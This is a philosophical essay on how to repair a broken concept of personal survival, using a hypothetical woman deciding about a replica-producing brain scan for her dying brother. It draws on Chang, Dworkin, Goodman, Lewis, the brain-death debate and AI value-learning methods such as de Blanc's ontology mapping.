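Kazimierz Kuratowski defined the ordered pair of x and y as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. The definition has to make two pairs equal only when their first terms are the same and their second terms are the same. Norbert Wiener had already given a different definition that also meets this requirement. The two definitions give a pair different sets as members, but this doesn't trouble mathematicians. W. V. Quine took ordered pairs as a model for explication in general. He thought people should work out which purposes the old expression served and find a less troublesome way to serve them.

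Mara can't settle her choice this way, because her purposes are part of what is in dispute. Astronomers wanted a useful classification, and mathematicians wanted a tool for defining relations. Mara wanted to know whom to save and whom to mourn, and the repairs differ on that. Similarity to the old concept doesn't help either, because all three repairs fit her record. Carnap's account therefore gives the decision view qualified support. Mara can choose well or badly, but the standard has to come from what she cares about.

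Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with an exact scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Mara might feel the same if an adviser told her that her brother would survive in the sense she had recently adopted. The objection is stronger for concepts that still work, but Mara's old concept implies that nobody ever survives. She still wants to know something about her brother, but she doesn't yet have a concept that lets her state what it is.

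### Reasons that a choice creates

Ruth Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that a choice without a correct answer needn't be arbitrary. She considers choices where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall, such as a choice between careers in law and philosophy. She denies that such options must be equally good. Suppose someone finds that lemon sorbet tastes neither better nor worse than apple pie. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but they may still not find it better than the sorbet. If the pie and sorbet had been equally good, the cream would have made the pie better than the sorbet. Chang describes the two as "on a par".

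Mara's options pass the same test. Suppose the clinic's replicas always forget the week before the scan, and then an engineer fixes the fault. Scanning is now a better option than it was, but Mara may be just as torn between scanning her brother and leaving him alone.

On Chang's view, most of people's reasons come from facts they didn't create. When these given reasons are on a par, a person can create a new reason for choosing one option by committing to some feature of it. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy then has a reason to become a philosopher that another person with the same options may lack. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it a moment later. People can also drift into an option because it is easy or pleases their parents, as Chang thinks many law students do. She counts drifting as rational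 too, though it creates no new reason.

Mara could then commit to her brother's memories and character, while her sister commits to his living brain, and neither would be making a mistake. This is the best available account of how a decision with no right answer could still be serious. But Chang doesn't accept everything in the argument about Mara. She thinks that if it were indeterminate what someone should do, they could reasonably settle it any way they liked, and the choice wouldn't be hard. In her account, it is determinate that the options are on a par.

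She also compares options only in some particular respect, such as goodness as a career. Mara doesn't know which respect to use. If she asks which option keeps her brother alive, the memory repair and the brain repair each give a clear winner. The options can be on a par only if she asks a broader question, such as what she has most reason to care about.

Commitment also has limits when somebody else's life is at stake. A student who commits to philosophy changes their own reasons. But if there is a fact about whether Mara's brother will wake up after the scan, she can't change it by committing to his memories as what counts. Her commitment could give her a reason to treat the replica as her brother, but that may be little comfort if she thinks her brother himself has to wake up.

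A more radical view gives choice a larger role than Chang does. It holds that nothing has value apart from people's attitudes, and that even the facts about what someone would want on reflection don't bind them. Suppose that Mara should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has full information. When she asks what to do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly her present situation, which is what she was asking. Eventually she has to choose without consulting a better-informed version of herself. Someone who learned that years of reflection would make them cruel could also refuse to treat that future self as an authority.

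This is a good description of a person who has run out of evidence. It is less convincing where every sensible way of reflecting agrees, as with the appendix operation, because we would naturally say that someone who rejected all of them was mistaken.

### If there is something to get right

Moral realists believe that some things matter whatever anyone thinks about them. For a realist, the right repair is the one that matches what matters, and Mara's divided attitudes show only that she doesn't yet know which one it is. This explains why she is afraid of getting the choice wrong. Realists can also point out that a concept can fit every judgment someone has ever made and still be wrong, as a slave owner's concept of a person may have done.

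Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* shows what discovering the right repair might be like. Parfit argued that most people falsely believe that survival involves a deep further fact beyond bodies, brains and experiences. He imagined surgeons moving each half of a person's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the original's memories and character. They can't both be the original, but Parfit thought it would be a mistake to regard dividing this way as being as bad as death. He concluded that what matters is the continuation of memory and character, and that having a replica is about as good as ordinary survival.

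If Parfit is right, Mara has a reason to sign that depends neither on her record nor on a commitment. But someone who cares about the brain's survival could agree with him about the divided patient, since half the brain lives on in each body, and still refuse the scan. Realism alone doesn't favour either view, and a realist can even allow that some questions have no answer. But if realism is true, we can't conclude that there is no right answer just because Mara is divided. Unless someone finds a decisive argument for one repair, Mara, whose brother is dying, still won't know which repair is right.

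The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges can discover what the law requires by interpreting past decisions. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he discusses an English case about a woman whose husband and children were in a road accident. She learned of it about two hours later and suffered lasting psychological harm after seeing them in hospital. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at the scene or reached it soon afterwards. Those decisions fit a rule that careless drivers must pay for any emotional harm they could reasonably have foreseen. They also fit a rule with an exception for cases where the cost would be out of all proportion to the driver's fault. According to Dworkin, a judge should ask which rule puts the whole legal record in its best moral light, and that rule was already part of the law, even if nobody had noticed.

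H. L. A. Hart, whose account of law Dworkin was attacking, thought that judges have discretion in such cases. A rule has a core of clear applications and a fringe where its words don't settle whether it applies, and at the fringe the judge makes "a fresh choice between open alternatives". Hart attributed this partly to ignorance of the future and partly to what he called indeterminacy of aim. People who ban vehicles from a park want peace and quiet, and they haven't thought about toy electric cars. When a child arrives with one, they have to decide for the first time how much quiet to give up for children's fun. In deciding, they make their original aim more definite.

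That description fits Mara. Her wish for her family to survive was definite enough for every situation that arose before the clinic opened. If she now chooses a repair, her choice can continue the old value even though that value did not already determine it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model's training data to legal precedent, which may leave a new case with several plausible resolutions. Judges then turn to considerations such as justice, equity and policy. Hart and Dworkin could agree about that and still disagree about whether the judge has found the law or made it. The difference matters most to the losing side. On Dworkin's view the loser was in the wrong all along, while on Hart's the court has applied a rule that didn't exist when the loser acted.

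Under Dworkin's test, Mara should choose the repair that puts her in the better light. The memory repair makes sense of the weeks she spent talking her father through his memories of her childhood. The brain repair makes sense of her sitting beside him while he was under anaesthetic and showed no sign of memory or character. Both make her look loving, so she needs a standard for deciding which light is better. If she already holds a standard that favours one repair, a fact about her settles the matter and premise 2 is false. If the standard holds whatever she thinks, Dworkin's reply becomes the realist's. If it comes from the interpreter, then the interpreter is making a value judgment, as Hart would say.

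Dworkin's judge relies partly on a personal sense of justice, and two conscientious judges can read the same cases differently. Dworkin would answer that at least one of them is mistaken. Even if he is wrong about that, he is right that fit is not the only way a record can support a repair. Someone who wants to show that Mara faces a decision should first try to justify each repair, not just check whether it fits her verdicts.

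### Verdicts that every repair shares

On one intermediate view, a verdict is settled if all the fitting repairs share it, and open otherwise. Mara can then discover that her brother would survive an appendix operation, but she has to decide about the scan. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, suggests building AI agents in a similar way, with several reward models that each score the options by giving slightly different weights to the same objectives. If all the models rank the same option highest, the agent prefers it, and if they conflict, it treats the choice as hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking.

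This seems right about most of ordinary life, but the result depends on which repairs count. If all $2^k$ ways of extending Mara's record count, then for every open case half give the answer yes and half give no. The record then settles nothing beyond the cases it already contains, so someone has to exclude the gerrymandered extensions. The same problem arises with the serious repairs. If all three of Mara's count, the brain transplant is an open case. If the same-organism repair is excluded, the other two both imply that the patient survives in the new body, so the decision to exclude it settles the transplant case. Some exclusions are beyond dispute, but the boundary between what Mara can discover and what she must decide is partly up to her.

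The jury of repairs can also be misleading. Each repair draws a sharp line, so they all imply that there is an answer to whether her brother survives the scan, though they differ on what it is. This agreement doesn't show that any of them matches a hidden fact.

### Identical tins

If no repair is right, perhaps it doesn't matter which one Mara takes. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished between choosing and picking. As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they decide for reasons, and pick when they are indifferent between the alternatives. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, someone who may take only one sweet from a bowl of identical sweets has a reason to take a sweet, but no reason to take one rather than another. If repairs were like this, premise 4 would do no harm, and an AI could innocently select one for Mara.

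But Mara isn't indifferent, as a shopper choosing between two identical tins is. The shopper has the same reasons for taking either tin, while Mara has strong but different reasons on each side. A penny off one tin would settle which to buy, but fixing the clinic's scanner needn't settle whether to use it. Mara will also care a great deal if she signs the form and a nurse files a refusal by mistake, even if she was torn until she signed. The shopper won't care if the assistant swaps her tin for the other one.

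Ullmann-Margalit contrasted small decisions like the one about the sweets with "opting", which means making a large decision that transforms a person and can't be reversed. The person remains troubled by the option they rejected. Opting describes Mara's choice much better, because if she refuses the scan, she may spend years wondering whether she let her brother die.

The stakes also affect whether a random choice is acceptable. Wang thinks a traveller torn between Lisbon and Barcelona may as well toss a coin, even if the cities aren't equally good. Tossing a coin seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. It might still be defensible for Mara and her sister if they disagreed and had an hour left. The toss would settle what they did about the scan, but not what either of them should value.

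### The redefinition of death

Death provides a historical test, because doctors once had to choose between criteria that had always coincided. Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped, so nobody needed to say which of these events was death. A ventilator could keep a patient's body warm and their heart beating for days after their brain had been destroyed.

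In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, published a report on such patients. It began: "Our primary purpose is to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death." The patients it described didn't respond even to pain, didn't move, couldn't breathe without the machine, and had no reflexes. Doctors were to confirm the diagnosis with a flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They also had to repeat the tests at least a day later and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

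Doctors can follow patients with these signs to find out whether any ever wake up, which is a question of fact. Whether the patients are already dead is a different kind of question, because someone who thought that death came with the last heartbeat could accept every test result and still say that they were alive.

The committee gave two reasons for needing a new definition. Patients with beating hearts and ruined brains were a great burden on their families, on hospitals, and on others who needed the beds. Outdated criteria could also cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Surgeons in South Africa had performed the first human heart transplant the previous December. The committee's reasons support treating the patients differently, but they aren't evidence that the patients are dead.

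The report treated the choice of a repair sometimes as a decision and sometimes as a discovery. It advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off for someone still alive under existing law. But it also said that no new statute should be necessary, since the law treated death as a question of fact for doctors to determine.

In 1981 a US presidential commission offered a different sort of reason, that the brain coordinates the other organs, so without it the body is no longer an organism as a whole. This claim can be tested against evidence, and the neurologist Alan Shewmon found some that counted against it. He collected cases in which the bodies of patients diagnosed as brain-dead went on healing wounds and fighting infections, in one case for more than fourteen years. In 2008 another presidential council accepted much of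 this criticism but defended the same criterion on new grounds. If people keep a criterion after giving up their reason for it, that reason probably wasn't what led them to it. A realist could reply that doctors had drawn the line in the right place before anyone could explain why.

The legal line between life and death also varied by place. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which allows a religious exemption from declarations of brain death, and the law there counted her as alive until 2018. The laws differed because New Jersey's legislators gave more weight to religious objections. That reason is intelligible, even though the result was similar to someone surviving a scan in Lyon and dying of the same scan in Turin, which seemed absurd.

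Doctors discovered that one sign of death could occur without the others and that certain patients didn't recover. Committees and legislatures then decided which sign should count, partly on practical grounds that they stated openly. This supports the decision view, but a committee makes rules for hospitals, and a family can follow those rules while privately believing that the patient is alive. A rule like that can't satisfy Mara, because she has to work out what she privately believes about her brother.

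### Hard choices for AI agents

Wang argues that AI agents face two separate problems with choices like Mara's. The identification problem is that they can't recognise a hard choice. The planning system of a driverless car, for example, scores each possible path for safety, comfort and progress, adds the scores with fixed weights, and picks the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the weights express a considered ethical view. A system like this always finds one option better or the two exactly equal, so it never identifies a choice as hard. Another method lists every option that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. But Wang points out that this list could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and no one finds it hard to choose between them.

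A jury of reward models might solve the identification problem, though Wang hasn't tested one. The resolution problem would remain. In Wang's sense, an agent resolves a hard choice when it moves from no preference to a preference by deliberating, and changes its own objectives in the process. If Sartre's student decides to join the Free French this way, he has partly changed who he is. Wang holds that no known technology lets an AI agent do this as people do, because even systems that revise their own rewards follow learning rules that people designed for human purposes.

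This second claim is less secure. Human deliberation also depends on habits of thought that nobody chose for themselves, and it isn't obvious why it should matter that a rule was designed. Wang also sets language models aside, arguing that they play the part of a decision-maker without weighing objectives of their own. That is harder to maintain about agents that carry out long tasks without supervision, because they do take one option over another, whatever happens inside them.

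Separating the problems is useful for Mara whether or not Wang is right about what AI systems can do. An AI that solved the identification problem could tell her that several sensible repairs fit her record and show her where they conflict. If it then resolved the choice by revising its own objectives, it would form a preference about survival but leave Mara without one. Wang's alternatives are to hand the choice back to a person or to pick at random. Handing it back is impractical for a car in traffic but suits Mara better, because she has days to decide. It fails if she is still undecided when her brother becomes too ill to scan, or if she asks the AI to decide for her. The AI would then need a rule for selecting a repair.

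## Simplicity, naturalness and least change as tie-breakers

Three kinds of rule seem to select a repair without consulting anybody's preferences. An AI could give Mara the simplest repair, the one that matches a real division in nature, or the one that changes least. Scientists follow similar rules when several theories fit their data, so these rules are not strange to propose. But a rule helps Mara only if it selects a single repair and she has a reason to base her decision about signing on that repair.

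The most basic version of the simplicity rule is to choose the repair with the fewest conditions. Of the six sensible ways to answer Mara's open cases, her three original repairs have one condition each and the others have two or three, so the rule leaves her original repairs tied. To choose among them, she needs a finer measure of simplicity, and how simple a repair looks depends on the words available to describe it.

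### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman demonstrated this with "grue", the colour word behind Arvan's example of an AI that tells the truth until a certain date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Suppose a gemmologist has examined hundreds of emeralds and found them all green. Those emeralds are also all grue, so they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the ones that nobody examines before t are blue.

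The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition includes a date. Goodman replies with a companion word, "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t.

| The stone | In our words | In the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before t, looks like grass | Green | Grue |
| Not examined before t, looks like grass | Green | Bleen |
| Examined before t, looks like the sky | Blue | Bleen |
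| Not examined before t, looks like the sky | Blue | Grue |

Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". To them, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or logic shows which one to use for predictions.

The brain and memory repairs are related in the same way. They agree in all of Mara's cases except after a scan or an erasure, when they give opposite verdicts. If a language had a basic word for the survival of the brain and none for memory, its speakers could still state the memory repair by saying that a person survives if the brain does, except after a scan or an erasure, when the person survives if the brain doesn't. Speakers with a basic word only for memory and character could state the brain repair with the same exception.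 Each repair looks gerrymandered when stated in the other's terms. English has ordinary words for both, so how they are stated in English doesn't count against either.

Goodman thought people prefer "green" because they have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in far more past predictions. He called such words entrenched. If two hypotheses have equally good records, the one with better-entrenched words overrides the other. If neither overrides the other, Goodman classed both as "nonprojectible", so his rule gives no way to choose between them.

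The best-entrenched word in Mara's town may well be "soul", but no repair can use it. People have made predictions using words for living bodies for much longer than words for brains, so entrenchment might favour the same-organism repair. But people talk a lot about bodies partly because bodies are easy to see, and that gives Mara no reason to think her brother's body is what matters.

Goodman described how people choose which words to use in predictions, but he didn't offer an ultimate justification for the choice. With emeralds, people may not need one, because after t somebody can dig up a new stone and look at it. Mara can't check her choice this way, because the brain repair and the memory repair both predict the same cheerful replica at the kitchen table. Nothing she sees there could show that she chose the wrong one.

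### Counting bits

A more exact rule measures simplicity by description length, the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest complete statement of a hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the hypothesis's prior probability. If L(B) and L(M) are the lengths of the brain and memory repairs, then

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(M)} = 2^{L(M)-L(B)}$$

Suppose the brain repair takes 20 bits and the memory repair takes 25. The ratio is then $2^5$, or 32 to 1. If these were the only candidates, an AI that used the rule would be 97% confident that Mara should refuse the scan.

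But those lengths depend on the language used. The invented figures below compare a language that has short words for parts of the body with one that has short words for states of mind.

| | Language of anatomy | Language of psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Same brain | 20 bits | 26 bits |
| Continuing memory and character | 25 bits | 21 bits |
| Prior ratio, brain to memory | 32 to 1 | 1 to 32 |

A standard result, the invariance theorem, limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis h,

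$$|L_1(h) - L_2(h)| \le c$$

The constant c is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages, which can easily be thousands of bits. It is the same for every hypothesis, but changing the language might make one repair longer and the other shorter. The theorem therefore guarantees that the brain repair will stay simpler only if its lead is more than 2c, and a lead of 5 bits is far too small.

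Scientists can usually tolerate this, because a constant matters less as data accumulate. If each observation favours one theory by a single bit, a few thousand observations will outweigh a bad choice of language. Mara's record is equally probable under both repairs, so it never outweighs the effect of the choice of language.

Description length is more useful against gerrymandered extensions. A rule with a separate verdict for each of twenty clinics is about nineteen bits longer than a rule with one verdict for all of them, which makes it about half a million times less probable. Someone could invent a language with a one-letter name for the longer rule, but nobody uses such a language. Description length is less useful for choosing between a rule stated in anatomical terms and one stated in psychological terms, because people use both vocabularies, often in the same conversation.

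It is also unclear why a short description should matter to Mara. In science, a complicated theory that fits every data point has often fitted the noise, so it predicts new measurements badly. That reason for preferring simplicity doesn't apply to Mara, who has no new measurements to predict. People's values aren't generally wrong just because they are complicated. A woman who loves two of her five cousins isn't making an error, although "all my cousins" is a shorter description. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, that some absurd accounts of what a person wants are among the simplest, is another reason not to treat brevity as a sign of what someone values.

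### Divisions in nature

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, pointed out that simplicity depends completely on vocabulary, because any theory can be reduced to a single short axiom. If a predicate F applies to everything in a world where the theory is true, and to nothing in any other world, then the whole theory can be stated as "everything is F". To prevent this, Lewis proposed allowing only basic words that refer to perfectly natural properties, the ones that mark the most fundamental divisions in the world.

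On Lewis's view, there is a property for every possible way of grouping things, however arbitrary. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, he writes that "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well." He therefore needed a way to distinguish natural groupings from arbitrary ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, for example, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being green is more natural than being grue. The difference is supposed to be objective, so it would hold even if there had never been any people. For Lewis, a property is more natural if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties.

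If this works, it removes the choice of language that was a problem for description length. One influential worry is that properties like greenness and grueness may have only infinitely long definitions in the vocabulary of fundamental physics, so they would count as equally natural. "Brain" and "memory" would presumably have the same problem.

Lewis used naturalness to explain what people's thoughts are about. He described a person's beliefs as probabilities over possible worlds, and their desires as scores for those worlds. An interpretation assigns a person beliefs and desires, and it fits if, whatever evidence they receive, what they do is at least as good as the alternatives by those beliefs and desires. Some pairs of worlds differ only in things the person never sees, so the person would see and do the same things in both, but in one of them everything out of sight is horrible. Swapping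 the probabilities and scores of two such worlds gives an interpretation that fits equally well. Enough swaps produce an interpretation in which an ordinary person hopes that everything out of sight is horrible.

Since fit can't exclude such interpretations, Lewis added a presumption in favour of natural contents. We should interpret someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. He treated Kripke's puzzle the same way. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so a person means addition by default and would have to do something special to mean quaddition.

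This is a serious challenge to the argument about Mara. Premise 2 says that no further fact about the person singles out one repair, but Lewis's extra fact isn't about the person. It concerns the candidates themselves. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes naturalness as something to trade off against fit, and Mara's three repairs fit her record equally well. Even a small difference in naturalness might then decide between them. (Scholars disagree about how Lewis meant naturalness to work here, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues against the orthodox interpretation.)

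One of Lewis's examples suggests which repair naturalness would favor. He compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of air and other matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is much easier to refer to because he has a real boundary, where the density and chemical make-up of matter change abruptly, and because many causal chains run through him. A human organism also has a boundary, as does a brain, although surgeons must cut through a good deal of tissue to remove one. A chain of memories has no boundary in space, but it has causes and effects. On this test the same-organism repair has a slight advantage. But if Mara would go home with the transplant patient in the new body, that evidence about which repair fits her could easily outweigh a slight difference in naturalness.

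Lewis's rule is also a rule for interpreting thoughts that someone already has. Before Mara learned that there are no souls, her thoughts about survival were about souls, and a soul would have been a very natural thing, with no parts and a sharp boundary. The rule therefore seems to support the reading on which her concept is broken, but it doesn't settle what she should care about next. Lewis denied that people are built to take a special interest in natural properties. He thought naturalness was part of what makes a thought about one thing rather than another.

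People often care about things that don't correspond to natural divisions. The encyclopedia lists being a cappuccino among the less natural properties, but that gives someone who wants a cappuccino no reason to prefer something with a neater definition, such as carbon dioxide. A couple with one adopted and one biological child have no reason to love only the biological one, although common descent is a cleaner division than membership of a family. Many natural divisions also matter to hardly anyone. Carbon-12 and carbon-13 differ objectively, for example, but people don't care which isotope the carbon in their brother's body is.

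A natural boundary does give someone a reason if they already care about what lies behind appearances. A person who buys a gold ring usually wants the metal, and would feel cheated by a convincing alloy. Mara may want her brother in this way, as something real behind his face and voice. But his organism, his brain and his memories are all real, so wanting the real thing doesn't determine which of them is her brother.

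### Whether different minds find the same concepts

The idea in AI research closest to Lewis's is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done most to develop. It predicts that very different minds, including AIs, will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. If this is true, an AI could find the concept of a tree in its own world model and be fairly confident that people mean the same thing by "tree".

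The evidence so far is encouraging but partial. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) compared models trained on images with models trained on text by checking whether images that one model treated as similar had captions that the other also treated as similar. Agreement tended to increase as the language models improved, but it reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the paper left open whether that should count as strong. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) translated the numerical codes that one text model assigns to documents into those of another, without any examples of matching codes. The best translations were very close to the real codes. All of these models learned from data people produced, so they may share human concepts partly for that reason.

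Wentworth and David Lorell added a mathematical result in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents who make the same predictions about observations but use different hidden variables to explain them. One agent is guaranteed to be able to translate a variable into the other's terms if the variable meets two conditions. Different parts of the evidence must each be enough to infer the variable, and once it is known, learning one part must not help predict the others.

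In ordinary life, a person's identity comes close to meeting both conditions. Mara can recognise her brother from his face, his voice or his stories about the boat. Once she knows it is him, she can learn little more about his face from his voice. So we should expect an AI to acquire a concept of her brother much like hers. At the clinic, the body in the machine supports one answer and the stories at the kitchen table support another, so the condition that made the concept easy to share no longer holds. The theorem explains well why people agreed about survival for so long, but it gives no guarantee for the case Mara has to decide.

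Some concepts also depend on the minds that use them. An AI would probably share our concept of an electron, but "easy to understand" means easy for a particular kind of mind. To predict people, an AI might still need a good model of what they find easy or care about. It could then predict that Mara will hesitate over the form, but predicting her hesitation doesn't resolve the question she is hesitating over.

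### The corridor with an extra square

Rules of least change start from the old concept instead of ranking the new ones. The most exact example is de Blanc's proposed method for carrying a goal from an old world model to a new one. His models have a finite number of states. Each action has a table T of the probabilities of moving between states, and a further table A gives what the agent would see in each state.

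The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. If U scores the old states, the agent can then score a new state by working out which old states it corresponds to and averaging their scores. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, called ψ here, and tries to make each model imitate the other as closely as possible. Writing 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the quantity to minimise is

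$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

Here x ranges over the agent's actions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two tables match and grows as they become more different. The first sum measures how well the agent could predict the effects of its actions by translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating that result back.

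De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started with random maps and improved them step by step. It found several maps that no small change could improve, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. That map matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

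The middle square has no counterpart in the old corridor. The map matched it to the second old square with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. This made no difference to an agent that wanted to be at the end. But if the agent had wanted to stand on the third old square, the same map would have given the new fourth square a score of 1 and the middle square a score of about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from comparing how the two models behave, not from anyone's judgment that the middle square is half as good.

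De Blanc doesn't give a rule for breaking exact ties, which can occur. Suppose an agent's old model contains two rooms that look alike, with one action that moves it from either room to the other, and the agent wants to be in the left-hand room. Its new model also contains two such rooms. Matching left with left and matching left with right both give a perfect score of zero. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels, so the names of the rooms can't break the tie. In a search like his, the random starting point would determine which room the agent wants to be in.

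Even where the method gives one answer, it can depend on how someone built the new model. Take a very simple version of the family that honours its ancestors. In their old model, an honest act makes the ancestors happy, a dishonest act makes them unhappy, and the family sees the same thing either way. Suppose the new model, without ghosts, has just one state. If p is the probability that φ matches this state with "happy", the part of the formula that depends on p is

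$$-2\log p - 2\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when p is 1/2. Every situation then gets the same score, so the family's actions don't affect it. Suppose instead that the new model has two states, which record whether the family's last act was honest. The formula then matches "honest" perfectly with "happy", and the family still values honesty. Neither model contains ghosts, and both predict the same observations. They differ only in whether they record the honesty of the last act, but only the repair that uses the second model keeps the old values.

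The method would probably treat the scan like the middle square. Mara's old model allows for a replica with her brother's soul and a replica without it, and the two would look and behave alike. If the method matched the real replica with each of them half the time, signing would count as giving her brother half of thirty years, against three weeks for refusing, so the even split would firmly favor signing. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped that others would improve on it. But an improved version with the same aim would still preserve how well the models predict, while Mara wants to preserve what she cared about in the old one.

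### As if Mara had always known

Yudkowsky's defaults are less exact, but he meant them for people. In the Arbital article on rescuing values, he suggests reducing the tension between people's emotional responses and the facts "with a minimum of added fuss and complexity". To do this, a person can imagine that they had always known the facts and that nobody had ever suggested panicking about them. Someone who had always known what heat is would probably have grown up liking warm rooms without seeing a problem.

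This is good advice against despair. If Mara had grown up knowing that there are no souls, she would hardly have concluded that nobody survives the night. She would have talked about survival as her non-religious neighbours do. But those neighbours have never settled what to think about replicas, so she would still arrive at the clinic with that question unanswered.

We could also imagine her growing up knowing about the clinic. If several of her classmates were replicas, she would probably find it obvious that people survive the scan. If the only replica she had ever heard of was a fraudster's copy of a dead millionaire, she might find it obvious that they don't. She would know all the facts about souls and scanners in either childhood, and the rule doesn't specify which one to imagine.

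Yudkowsky's other default lets people who had believed in caloric return to their earlier feelings about warmth, but it applies only to theories that rest on factual mistakes. His contrasting example is Alice, who believes in private property and then learns that her possessions are made of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her theory of property didn't rest on a mistake about atoms, so she can adapt it to physics without returning to the feelings that came before it.

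To apply this rule to Mara, we would have to know where each of her principles came from. One of them, that nobody can be in two places at once, counts against the memory repair. Under the rule, she must discard this principle if she believed it because a soul can't be in two bodies, but she can keep it if she believed it because she had never seen anyone in two rooms at once. She may not remember which reason she had, or she may have had both.

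Going back also works only if the person had an earlier concept to return to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens whose built-in sense of right and wrong is to obey a Hive Queen who knows everything. When they find out that she doesn't, they have no earlier feelings to return to. They could accept orders from a queen who merely knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. Some psychologists, including Paul Bloom, think that young children naturally regard minds as separate from bodies. If so, Mara's belief in souls may be partly like the aliens' belief in their queen, and she may never have had an idea of survival that didn't involve souls.

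Yudkowsky doesn't claim that his defaults settle how much to discard. He thinks an AI working out what someone would want might reasonably keep the person's explicit moral theories unless this involved an enormous stretch, distrust theories they reached by fragile reasoning, or use only the feelings that came before any theory. One proposal is to let the person look at the results and reject any policy that horrifies them. But he notes that an ancient Greek might have been horrified by how little later people care about a glorious death in battle.

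### Extending the factorial

Mathematicians sometimes solve a problem of this shape completely. The factorial of a whole number n is the product of all the whole numbers up to n, so 4! is 24. To extend it to fractions, we need a curve through infinitely many known points, and many curves pass through them all. The usual choice is the gamma function, Γ, which satisfies Γ(n + 1) = n! and also keeps the factorial's rule for getting from one value to the next:

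$$\Gamma(1) = 1, \qquad \Gamma(x+1) = x\,\Gamma(x)$$

But so does a rival with a small wave added:

$$f(x) = \Gamma(x)\,(1 + 0.1 \sin 2\pi x)$$

The wave is zero at every whole number, so f gives the correct factorials. The wave also repeats when x increases by 1, so f obeys the same rule as the gamma function. But the two functions differ between whole numbers. At x = 1.25, for example, the gamma function is about 0.906 and f is about 0.997.

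The Bohr–Mollerup theorem shows that one further requirement singles out Γ among positive functions. The function must be log-convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph of its logarithm never passes below the graph. The wave in f breaks this requirement near x = 1.25. A wave a hundred times smaller would also break it, but only after x passes about 26, because the graph of log Γ gets straighter as x increases.

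The factorials themselves don't require log-convexity. Mathematicians are willing to require it because the function it selects, Γ, appears in formulas throughout probability and physics. Requiring an extension to complex numbers to stay bounded on a certain strip also selects Γ. Someone with other purposes can use another function without making a mistake. Hadamard's gamma function, for example, matches the factorials and is finite everywhere, whereas Γ is infinite at zero and the negative whole numbers. But Hadamard's function does not satisfy Γ's rule for getting from one value to the next.

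Mara's case lacks this kind of support. Usefulness can't decide between the repairs because they differ over what she should be trying to achieve. The rules also give conflicting results. Entrenchment tends to favour the organism, description length gives different results in different languages, and de Blanc's method would probably count the replica as half a brother.

A requirement that Mara finds obvious might do better. She already holds that nobody can be in two places at once. Suppose that, on reflection, she also accepts that whether her brother survives as some later person depends only on him and that person, not on whether a third person exists. It would be strange if his survival depended on whether a technician in another room had switched on a second machine. Together, these principles rule out the memory repair, because if one replica would be her brother, then each of two replicas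 would be, and he would be in two places at once. They also rule out the brain repair, because surgeons could in principle put each half of his brain into a different body. Of her three repairs, only the one based on being the same living organism is left.

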